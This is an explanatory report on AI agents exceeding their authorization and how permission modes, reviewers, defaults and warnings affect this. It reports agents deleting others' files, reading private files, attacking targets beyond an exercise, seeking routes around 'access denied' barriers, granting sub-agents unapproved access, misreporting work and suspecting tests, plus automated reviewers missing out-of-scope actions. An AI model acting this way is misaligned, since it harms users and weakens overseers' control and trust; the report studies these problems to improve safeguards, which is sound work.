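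Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the benchmark in November on newer versions of three products. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. These rates can't be used to rank the reviewers, because each one judged a different set of actions, proposed by its own agent. The wording of the request strongly affected what the agents attempted. Of the requests that named the exact target, 0–3% led to an out-of-scope proposal. When requests gave a range of tickets without saying that only the user's own items counted, the share was 31% for both Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex.

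It is debatable whether all 143 out-of-scope actions count as overreach, because the answer key marked 132 of them out of scope under rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and it proposed deleting a colleague's. But an agent that doesn't know whose files it may delete can ask, or delete only the user's own. These agents instead treated the files they could reach as files they were allowed to delete.

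Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which owner, environment and software component the agent could touch. The reviewers' miss rates on the same recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents redid all the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

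Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model didn't have this effect. In Codex, the stronger reviewer missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual one missed 77. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to make the more detailed judgment, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

The added sentences came from the answer key, so they contained every rule the agent needed. Marta would probably forget some. She might think to protect her colleagues' drafts but not the templates that everyone uses.

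### How reviewers handle unclear permission

Even a reviewer that recognizes that an action is unauthorized may approve it because the likely damage is small. Codex's reviewer rates both how far the user has authorized an action and how risky it is. After Yang and colleagues stated the scope, the reviewer gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible.

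Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, Claude Code's reviewer identified the danger but read too much into something the user had said. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history, but the reviewer may treat it as if it did. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

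A defense against prompt injection can also make overreach harder to spot. Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the tools return, so planted text in a web page or file can't reach it that way. However, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer may need the earlier output to tell that the job belongs to someone else. Yang and colleagues measured this effect by having several models review the same actions. With the scope stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when tool outputs were hidden and 4% when they were visible.

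### Everyday tasks and different products

AmPermBench covers technical work and deliberately vague requests. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of tasks, including travel, health care, finance and office work. The researchers developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The test environment never blocked the forbidden action, so only the agent's own restraint could prevent it.

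Agents overreached in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model, its reasoning setting and the software around it. In one task, the user wanted a target figure from the agent's workspace, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file. Every task could be completed without overreaching, yet 19.1% of the completed runs still included it. Overall, the rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

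In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to overreach more often than malicious instructions did (23.5% versus 17.6%). A model that resists prompt injection can therefore still misuse its access, so attack tests alone miss some overreach. Zhang and colleagues counted only forbidden actions they had defined in advance, so the agents may have overreached in other ways too.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may ask more often on tasks where the boundary is easier to see. The simulated user also gave consistent answers and refused every forbidden proposal, whereas a busy person may just click "approve". *DelegationBench* (2026) found that, when acting, models ask for permission less often than their own judgments suggest they should.

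The product a model runs in can affect how often it overreaches. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues ran the same models in four coding agents on harmless tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code, which ran with its permission checks off. The gap suggests that permission policy matters a great deal, but the products also differ in their instructions and tools, and the OpenHands figure leaves out runs that timed out. The models are also older than those in the other tests. In *SNARE* (2026), a second benchmark from the spring, agents overreached in 19.51% of the harmless tasks.

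Qu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the stated scope from a request. In 76 matched scenarios in Claude Code, this raised Sonnet 4.6's overreach rate from 3.9% to 15.8%. GLM-4.6's rate rose by 17.1 percentage points in those scenarios but by only 2.6 points in a larger set where wording, files and other details also varied. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand, so stating the scope probably helps less in general than the near-perfect results on AmPermBench suggest.

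### What developers ask of their models

In their written guidance, developers distinguish between having access and having permission to use it. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Its October 29, 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want. An edition from September 2025 told models to act within an agreed scope, limit side effects and tell the user about them. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists standards of a good professional, including staying within what one was asked and authorized to do, handling entrusted tools and access responsibly, and being honest about mistakes. Anthropic also asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, when stopping to check with a person is most likely to be worth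 the delay.

Under Anthropic's more specific instructions to its automated reviewer, the user's request determines what is authorized, and anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user approves it. A request to clean up old branches, for example, doesn't permit a mass deletion. If agents and reviewers had followed this rule consistently, they would have asked the user about or blocked most of the out-of-scope actions on AmPermBench.

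OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy that lists when they must stop and ask, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages. OpenAI tested models with and without this policy in simulated workplaces, using vague instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions to provoke mistakes. The table shows how often each model caused an unintended outcome, such as disclosing data or making an unauthorized payment.

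| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With the confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

A written policy can change how a model uses its access even when its permissions stay the same. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra did much better than Sol without the policy and gained little from it. Its rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

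OpenAI also expects models not to look for a way around a barrier. In another of its tests, models ran into a warning such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards its products normally have.

Serious overreach was much rarer when OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation. A monitoring model flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times (0.063% of tasks) for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's cases, the user wanted a helper that would run every hour to find and fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every action available through its chat, code and task-tracking connections, and turned off approval for individual actions.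 An agent can therefore give another agent more access than the user chose. OpenAI cautions that its employees' coding tasks may not resemble customers' work.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, although it behaved better than most earlier Claude models.

Explicit limits also helped in an outside test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

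Astra also often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, which makes its behavior harder to interpret. These results may overstate the danger if a model attacks only targets it thinks are simulated, or understate it if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its own tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

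OpenAI also tested whether models report their work honestly, using coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims, such as reports of work the models hadn't done. In these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. If Marta's agent deletes a colleague's draft and reports only that it tidied the folder, she may not find out until the colleague looks for the file.

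## Experiments on default settings and standing rules

Agents often act as if they may use anything they can access, so the access users allow matters a lot. Much of that access comes from default settings, which the vendor chose and users left unchanged. Most research on defaults concerns pensions, organ donation and shopping. The main experiment on agents tests standing rules, which, like defaults, determine in advance what an agent may do.

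### Why defaults stick

White (2021) recounts two well-known results in *The Limits of Defaults*. When an employer enrolled new staff in a retirement plan unless they objected, 86% took part, compared with 50% when they had to sign up themselves. In an experiment on organ donation, 82% agreed to donate when the form assumed consent and 42% when it assumed refusal. When people had to choose with nothing preselected, 79% agreed, so assuming consent raised agreement by three points and assuming refusal lowered it by 37. The effect of a default therefore depends on what people would have chosen without one. If most users would let an agent read their email but not send it, preselecting "send" changes the outcome far more than preselecting "read".

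*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three reasons why people stay with a preselected option. First, staying takes less effort, and someone who finds the option acceptable may never look at the others. Second, people read the preselection as advice from whoever designed the choice, so defaults work less well when people distrust the designer. Third, people judge the alternatives against the option they already seem to have, so switching can feel like a loss.

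Users may also keep a default simply because they don't know the setting exists. Experiments can easily miss this because they usually put the choice in front of participants, whereas Marta may never open the page that shows her agent's permission mode. Users like her keep whatever the vendor chose, so keeping it doesn't show what they want.

### How strong the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, drawn from 35 articles and covering 73,675 people. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no outcomes, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

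The effect of defaults varied widely. The default clearly worked in 46 of the comparisons, had no clear effect in ten, and backfired in two. Chance explains only about 2% of this variation. Defaults had more influence on consumer purchases and probably less on environmental choices. They also had more influence where two trained raters judged that the design implied a recommendation or made the default look like the status quo. The effort needed to change the default made no measurable difference, but the researchers warn that few of the studies varied it much. Governments and companies do vary it. For example, Chile once let people decline to be organ donors by ticking a box and later required a notarized statement.

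A meta-analysis can pool only the studies that researchers have published or shared, and striking results are easier to publish than null ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Adjusting for the missing studies raised the average effect to 0.80, but they advise caution because such checks can be misleading when effects vary this much.

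*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022), a much larger review, started a dispute over this problem. It pooled 447 effects of "nudges", which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Defaults are one kind of nudge. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same data with a method that estimates how many unwelcome results went unpublished. It applied the method to all the effects and again to only the most precise estimate from each study.

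| Kind of nudge | Original average | Adjusted, all effects | Adjusted, most precise effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of the reanalysis is stronger than its result for the group that includes defaults. For that group, the adjusted effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.43, and the data fit an effect about as well as no effect. When only the most precise estimates are used, the data fit an effect about three times better than no effect. Maier and colleagues give no separate figure for defaults, and they note that some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

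The research-methods blog Data Colada called the mean of such different studies meaningless, and in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* Maier and colleagues agreed that the differences between studies are an important issue. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (2026) adds that the adjusted averages depend on the assumption that true effects spread symmetrically around their mean. Under that assumption, a mean near zero requires many unpublished negative effects, since 91% of the published ones are positive. Those may exist, but the same data would result if most nudges did almost nothing and a few worked well.

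That objection is fair, but the blog's own alternative is weaker evidence than it seems. It averages only the positive part of the estimated effects and gets 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the method. An average like that can be large even if nudges have no effect on average. If true effects were centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive ones would average about 0.40. The figure shows that some nudges may be powerful, but it doesn't help a designer predict which ones.

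Defaults very probably have some effect, given the results from the retirement plan and dozens of direct comparisons. But the 27-point average is a poor forecast for an agent's permission mode, because results varied widely across contexts and none of these comparisons involved software that acts on the user's behalf.

### Two changes of default in ordinary software

Two large software companies have changed security defaults for millions of customers at once. These changes show how defaults work outside an experiment, but without a comparison group, their effects are hard to separate from those of other events at the time.

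A macro is a small program inside a document, and for years criminals emailed Office files with malicious ones. Office used to show a yellow bar with a button that enabled the macro, so the attacker only had to persuade the recipient to click it. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet, which Windows marks with a hidden tag. The new warning has no such button, so a user who wants to run the macro has to remove the tag in the file's properties or use a similar workaround. Microsoft began the rollout that spring, paused it in early July after complaints, and resumed it later that month.

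The security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of macros in email campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, their use of other formats, such as disk images and Windows shortcut files, rose by nearly 175%. Attackers switched partly because documents inside some of these formats did not carry the tag Windows uses to mark files from the internet.

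The new default can't account for the whole fall. Proofpoint's measurement period begins four months before the announcement and ends before many customers had the change. It also includes Microsoft's separate decision to switch off an older type of Excel macro. Attackers may have moved away from macros early because Microsoft had announced the change. The figures count what attackers sent, so they don't show whether fewer people's computers were infected. Microsoft also made the unsafe option harder to reach, and a company that preselected "block" but left the old button in place might have achieved much less.

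Amazon changed the default settings of S3, an online storage service where customers keep files in containers called buckets. New buckets were always private, but customers or their software often made them public by mistake. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to every new bucket by default and turned off an older system of file-by-file permissions. A customer who wants a public bucket must now remove the block before granting access, so a single wrong permission no longer exposes the files.

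Datadog, a company that monitors cloud accounts, found that the share of its customers' Amazon storage buckets with a block on public access rose from about 73% in 2023 to 79% in 2024. The share that were effectively public stayed near 1.5%. One reason may be that Amazon's new default didn't apply to existing buckets. Another possible reason is that Amazon's web console already used the safer settings, so the change mainly affected buckets that customers created through code. Some buckets are also public on purpose, because they hold websites or open data. These figures therefore don't establish whether the default prevented leaks, especially since awareness of the problem was growing too.

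Amazon's decision has a direct parallel in agents. A safer default for new connections does nothing about the access that Marta granted last year.

### Standing rules that send the decision back

A standing rule might fix both careless defaults and repeated approval prompts, since the user decides only once. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this idea on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software.

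Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterward. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and the day's tasks called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly that the user was traveling, and reading the user's private messages.

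One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which had already let through eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. No option was preselected. Five harmless actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

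| | Approve each action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjustment for the actions and their order, or about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but after Yan counted the time people spent writing them, the saving was about 13 seconds and could easily have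 been due to chance. The saving might grow over months of use, since a user writes the rules only once.

The rules were weak because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Nearly half the participants chose "ask" for all four of their rules. There were 245 chances for overreach across the 35 participants. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the user as prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

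Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the day's tasks. Participants couldn't know that when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the assistant then asked to read their private messages, 17 of the 23 agreed. In all, 36 of the 70 private-information actions went ahead. If the form had preselected "never" for this category alone and everyone had kept it, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 39.6% to about 54%, roughly the same as with the automated reviewer. The study tested rules rather than defaults, so it doesn't show how many people would have kept the preselected "never".

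The higher approval rate among prompted people with standing rules, which held for all seven actions, is harder to explain. Fewer prompts can't be the reason, since the automated-reviewer group saw about as few and approved far less. Part of the gap arises because someone firmly opposed to an agent reading private data would have chosen "never" and received no prompt, leaving a more willing group to answer. But this can't explain the whole gap, because more overreach went ahead among standing-rules participants overall, including those who chose "never". Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't confirm this, although all three groups reported feeling in control, including the one with the weakest protection.

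Participants also changed their minds. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them how an assistant should handle similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant who had said "never" to something later received a prompt about it under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Their resolve may have been weak, or a concrete request may have looked more reasonable than an abstract one.

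Yan counts an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't call for it, even when the user approves it. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would consider good service. A user who agrees to $12 of travel insurance may want it. The results therefore show how often unrequested actions went ahead, which isn't the same as how often they harmed users. This limitation matters less for reading private messages or deleting records, where approval was also much higher under standing rules.

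The study has several other limits. Yan worked alone, the groups were small, and participants had no money or data at stake in a scripted session of about 11 minutes. The three designs differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan also recruited extra people into the standing-rules group after the first round, which weakens the random assignment. When Yan analyzed only the first round, with 16 people in that group, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. The late recruits therefore didn't create the result, although 16 people is a small sample. The four categories were also very broad. A user who wanted to allow messages to a roommate but not public posts had no rule for that, so "ask" was the sensible choice.

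A real product would have one more weakness because it would need software to categorize actions, which Yan did by hand in the study. The software would have to recognize, for example, that a tool called "archive_purge" deletes things. Yan built such a classifier using a language model and simulated "never" rules on 120 real tools. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. Sending doubtful cases to the user lowered this to 11% but caused more unnecessary prompts.

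Yan suggests that interfaces should show users which future actions an "ask" rule would require them to approve. Another suggestion is to build narrower rules from a user's past approvals. For example, if Marta approves three messages to the same plumber, the product could offer to allow messages to him without asking, but still ask before messaging anyone new.

### Learning rules from past choices

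In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what users would allow. They gave 205 people scenarios in which an assistant asked for personal data to complete a task, such as booking travel or filing taxes. Participants could share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always. In a quarter of the scenarios, some of the requested data was unnecessary for the task.

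Participants often shared data that the task didn't need. Only 3% never did, and nobody made the right choice on every item. When participants mistakenly judged unnecessary data to be necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. They were more careful with sensitive data, choosing "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests but 22% of finance requests. More people avoided "always share" altogether when requests included unnecessary data.

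Wu and colleagues then trained a model on each person's earlier answers and those of similar people. It predicted the remaining answers correctly 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 94.4% on the quarter of requests where the model was most confident, and 66.9% when it had no history for the person.

The researchers used only "always" and "never" answers, and 69% of those were "always". A program that shared everything would therefore be right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the model without any history. The full model did much better, but it still wrongly shared about 15% of the data that people had refused to share. It was least accurate on payment details, where mistakes do the most harm. Its accuracy there was 59%, mostly because it refused requests that users would have allowed. Wrongly refusing is safer than wrongly sharing, but it makes a travel agent less useful if the agent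 won't use a credit card.

Leaving out the "once" answers also removed the cases in which people wanted to decide each time. Yan's participants chose the equivalent of "once" for four rules out of five. A correct prediction only matches what the user would have clicked, so if users share too much, a model that copies them perfectly will also share too much, and will do it faster than they would.

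*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives another reason not to turn past approvals into standing rules. Users may approve repeatedly because of fatigue or pressure to deliver, so their approvals aren't evidence that they want the system to keep making the same decision. This concern applies to several designs in Michael and Roesner's survey, including two that treat a user's answer as a policy change and apply it to later requests.

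A learned rule can fail even when the original decision was sound. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways to involve users in an agent's permissions. One of its six permission assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's account of the results, a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. *Janus* includes an example in which someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. If the user approves the request because it came from a cousin, the rule "share reunion details with people who ask" would fit that decision but would also let the agent give the details to a stranger.

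Brigham and colleagues found that user input could greatly strengthen privacy and security, that AI help could lighten the user's work, and that no design was best in every situation. They tested the assistants in three scenarios with three simulated users. Simulation makes it practical to compare many designs and to include a user who tires of prompts, but the results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. Yan's participants approved things they had earlier ruled out, which suggests that real users are hard to simulate accurately.

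### Anthropic changes the default for Claude

When Michael and Roesner examined Claude and Codex in May and June 2026, both asked the user for approval by default. On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions of Claude Code on most individual and team plans would start in automatic mode from August 14. Anthropic switched people who had never chosen a mode and sent them a notice. Those who had chosen one might see a single prompt asking whether to switch. On October 22, Anthropic said that new sessions in most other Claude apps would also start in automatic mode a week later on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

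The main argument for the change is that the old default had stopped working as intended. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Many customers had also stopped relying on approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began in full access mode, and nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules allowing shell commands, often broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. For those users, automatic mode adds a check they lacked. It suspends allow rules that would permit arbitrary code and restores them when the user leaves the mode.

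Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in automatic mode. This supports the change only weakly, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because flagged sessions aren't typical. A trial that assigned the starting mode at random would have given stronger evidence.

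The evidence also comes from coding. Anthropic states that the figures in its announcement apply to Claude Code, and that it used the findings to strengthen automatic mode across its products. Marta's agent risks emailing the wrong tenant or sharing a file too widely, rather than deleting branches or restarting servers. A reviewer that recognizes destructive commands may be worse at recognizing these mistakes. Even within coding, there is some reason for doubt, because reviewers approved most out-of-scope actions in tests with vague requests.

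Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. In its announcement, the company presents longer unattended work as a benefit of the new mode and reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose the mode, so the figure may partly reflect how they differ from other customers. This doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but if people treat a default as advice, the advice comes from a company that gains when its agents do more. Anthropic gave individual customers a week's notice of the August change, but at first left the mode optional for large organizations so that administrators could review it.

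Any single default will also suit some users badly. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who need that advice have to find it and change the setting, and research on defaults suggests many won't. Michael and Roesner criticize the options users are given, because commercial agents often offer either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users can barely inspect or control.

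In Yan's experiment, most participants wanted the assistant to ask, which counts against a default that usually doesn't. But when it did ask, they approved two-thirds of the overreach, which is a reason not to rely on their answers. The study's automated reviewer doesn't settle the question either, because it referred every doubtful action to the participant. Claude's reviewer blocks such actions instead. Claude then usually looks for another way or asks, and the app returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

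Microsoft's change to Office and Anthropic's change to Claude both took a decision away from users who often made it badly. By default, Office leaves the macro off, whereas Claude goes ahead unless the reviewer objects.

### What European law requires of defaults

European Union law limits the default settings vendors can choose. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organizations to use, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can access it. The default must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned takes action. In September 2023, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because it had made children's accounts public by default.

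An agent product that published conversations or files without the user doing anything would probably break that rule. Permission modes are harder to judge, because Article 25 concerns the use of personal data and has no rule on whether software must ask before it acts. The duty falls on whoever decides why and how the data is used, often the customer as well as the vendor. A private person sorting family email is exempt, but a lettings agency in the EU that handles tenants' records is not. If Marta's agency were in the EU, it would have to consider whether adding up one plumber's invoices justifies giving the agent the whole mailbox. It could limit the agent's access by forwarding the invoices to a separate account and connecting only that one.

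## Experiments on warnings and approval prompts

When vendors leave a decision to the user, they usually add text to help. A warning shown when the user turns a feature on, such as Google's consent screen for Gmail, covers everything the agent may later do, but the user has no specific action to judge yet. An approval prompt covers one action and can give its details, but it interrupts the task and soon appears again. Phones and browsers used both long before agents did, and researchers measured how people responded.

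### Permission lists on Android phones

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions on a screen just before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) asked 308 users online what they had looked at before their last installation, and 17.5% mentioned permissions. Because people tend to overstate their caution in surveys, the researchers also watched 24 people install an app on their own phones, without revealing that the study was about security. Four looked at the permissions. Ten knew about the list but didn't look, and the other ten didn't know it existed.

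Reading the list wouldn't have helped most of them much. Survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. Android's layout caused some of the errors by putting the permission to place phone calls under a large heading about services that cost money. Thirty people knew this permission let the app make calls, while 27 thought it let the app charge their credit card.

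People also had trouble telling what an app could not do. Felt and colleagues asked 25 people to read the permissions of an app they already used and say whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. To rule this out, a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for text messages and notice that it isn't on the app's list.

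Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings describe risks instead of resources. "Full Internet access", for example, names a resource, so users have to work out the risk themselves. They also advised hiding permissions with no clear risk, because about 90% of apps triggered a warning and three participants said they had stopped reading the warnings. They opposed letting users grant permissions one at a time until users understood permissions better, because more choices would add complexity but not control. They didn't test new wording, so these recommendations are based on their view of what was wrong with the existing warnings.

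Marta's Gmail consent screen has much the same form. It appears once, before she has asked for anything, and lists what the app can do with her mail. A warning about risk might instead state that anyone who emails her could try to give instructions to her agent, but it couldn't cover the risks her other features add.

A few attentive Android users could warn others about a bad app. Six of the 25 people interviewed had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles. Such warnings may work less well for agents, because a reviewer can tell Marta about a dishonest connector but probably not about the risks of using an honest one with her calendar and browser.

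### Browser warnings that most people heeded

Browser data show that people do not generally ignore security warnings, although the Android results might suggest that they do. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed during ordinary browsing in the spring and early summer of 2013. Each warning filled the page and discouraged the user from continuing. The table shows how often users clicked through.

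| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be phishing for passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Browsers showed the malware and phishing warnings only for sites on a list of known threats, and the list was almost always right. Identity warnings, by contrast, often came from a harmless mistake in a website's setup, so a user who clicked through was often right to do so. An agent's approval prompt usually appears because the action belongs to a broad class, such as running a command, not because software has detected danger. If one prompt in a thousand involves a dangerous action, people soon learn, correctly, that a prompt is not a sign of danger.

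Akhawe and Felt also found that extra clicks did little to deter people. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome's users got past the warning more often. About 85% of the people who reached the last step of Firefox's identity warning completed it. The researchers suggest that people decide once and then make however many clicks it takes.

The placement of information seemed to matter more. Chrome named the specific identity problem in the main text, and its click-through rate ranged from 57.4% for an expired certificate (the file used to verify a site's identity) to 81.8% for one from an unknown issuer. Firefox left the problem out of its main warning, and the type of problem made little difference to whether users confirmed. Users rarely looked for more detail. They clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of identity warnings,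 and nobody in the sample opened Firefox's "Technical Details". If Marta needs to know that an attachment contains tenants' bank details, that fact has to be in the prompt itself.

Repetition probably explains part of the gap between the browsers on identity warnings. Firefox could save an exception, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Chrome's users also clicked through warnings about the most common identity problem fastest and most often. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and Chrome didn't let users bypass the warning on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

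Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, which is popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows. Linux gives no special protection against phishing, so Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take the risk.

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. They write that recent design changes had led more people to heed warnings, although earlier research suggested that many still didn't understand them. A browser warning can protect people who don't understand it, because leaving the page is nearly always the safe choice. Refusing every request from an agent would also be safe, but it would prevent the agent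 from doing tasks such as adding up Marta's invoices.

### How attention fades with repetition

Habituation, a weakening response to something a person encounters repeatedly, is one cause of approval fatigue and can begin even when prompts are few. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured it in two experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In the first, people viewed 260 warnings a day for five days while researchers scanned their brains and tracked their eyes. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the week.

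The second experiment measured behavior by having 102 students install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. They used their own phones and an app store that the researchers had secretly built, and saw about five permission warnings a day. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or recording audio at any time. The students had to pass a quiz on those permissions before starting.

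At first the students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%. For the other group, the store changed the warning's appearance each time, using 16 designs, half of them animated. That group still rejected 76%.

The students knew which permissions to refuse, so ignorance doesn't explain the decline. Rarity doesn't explain it either, since more than a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission. Students may instead have noticed that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app, and decided that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues answer that nothing bad happened to the group with changing warnings either, yet its caution declined less. This supports habituation as one cause but doesn't rule out false alarms as another, because that group also became less careful.

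Changing a prompt's appearance is easy, but three weeks at five warnings a day is a mild test. Anthropic writes that permission prompts can require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A new design might lose its effect much faster at that rate.

Vance and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people clicked through a rapid series of identical messages before the text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

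### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

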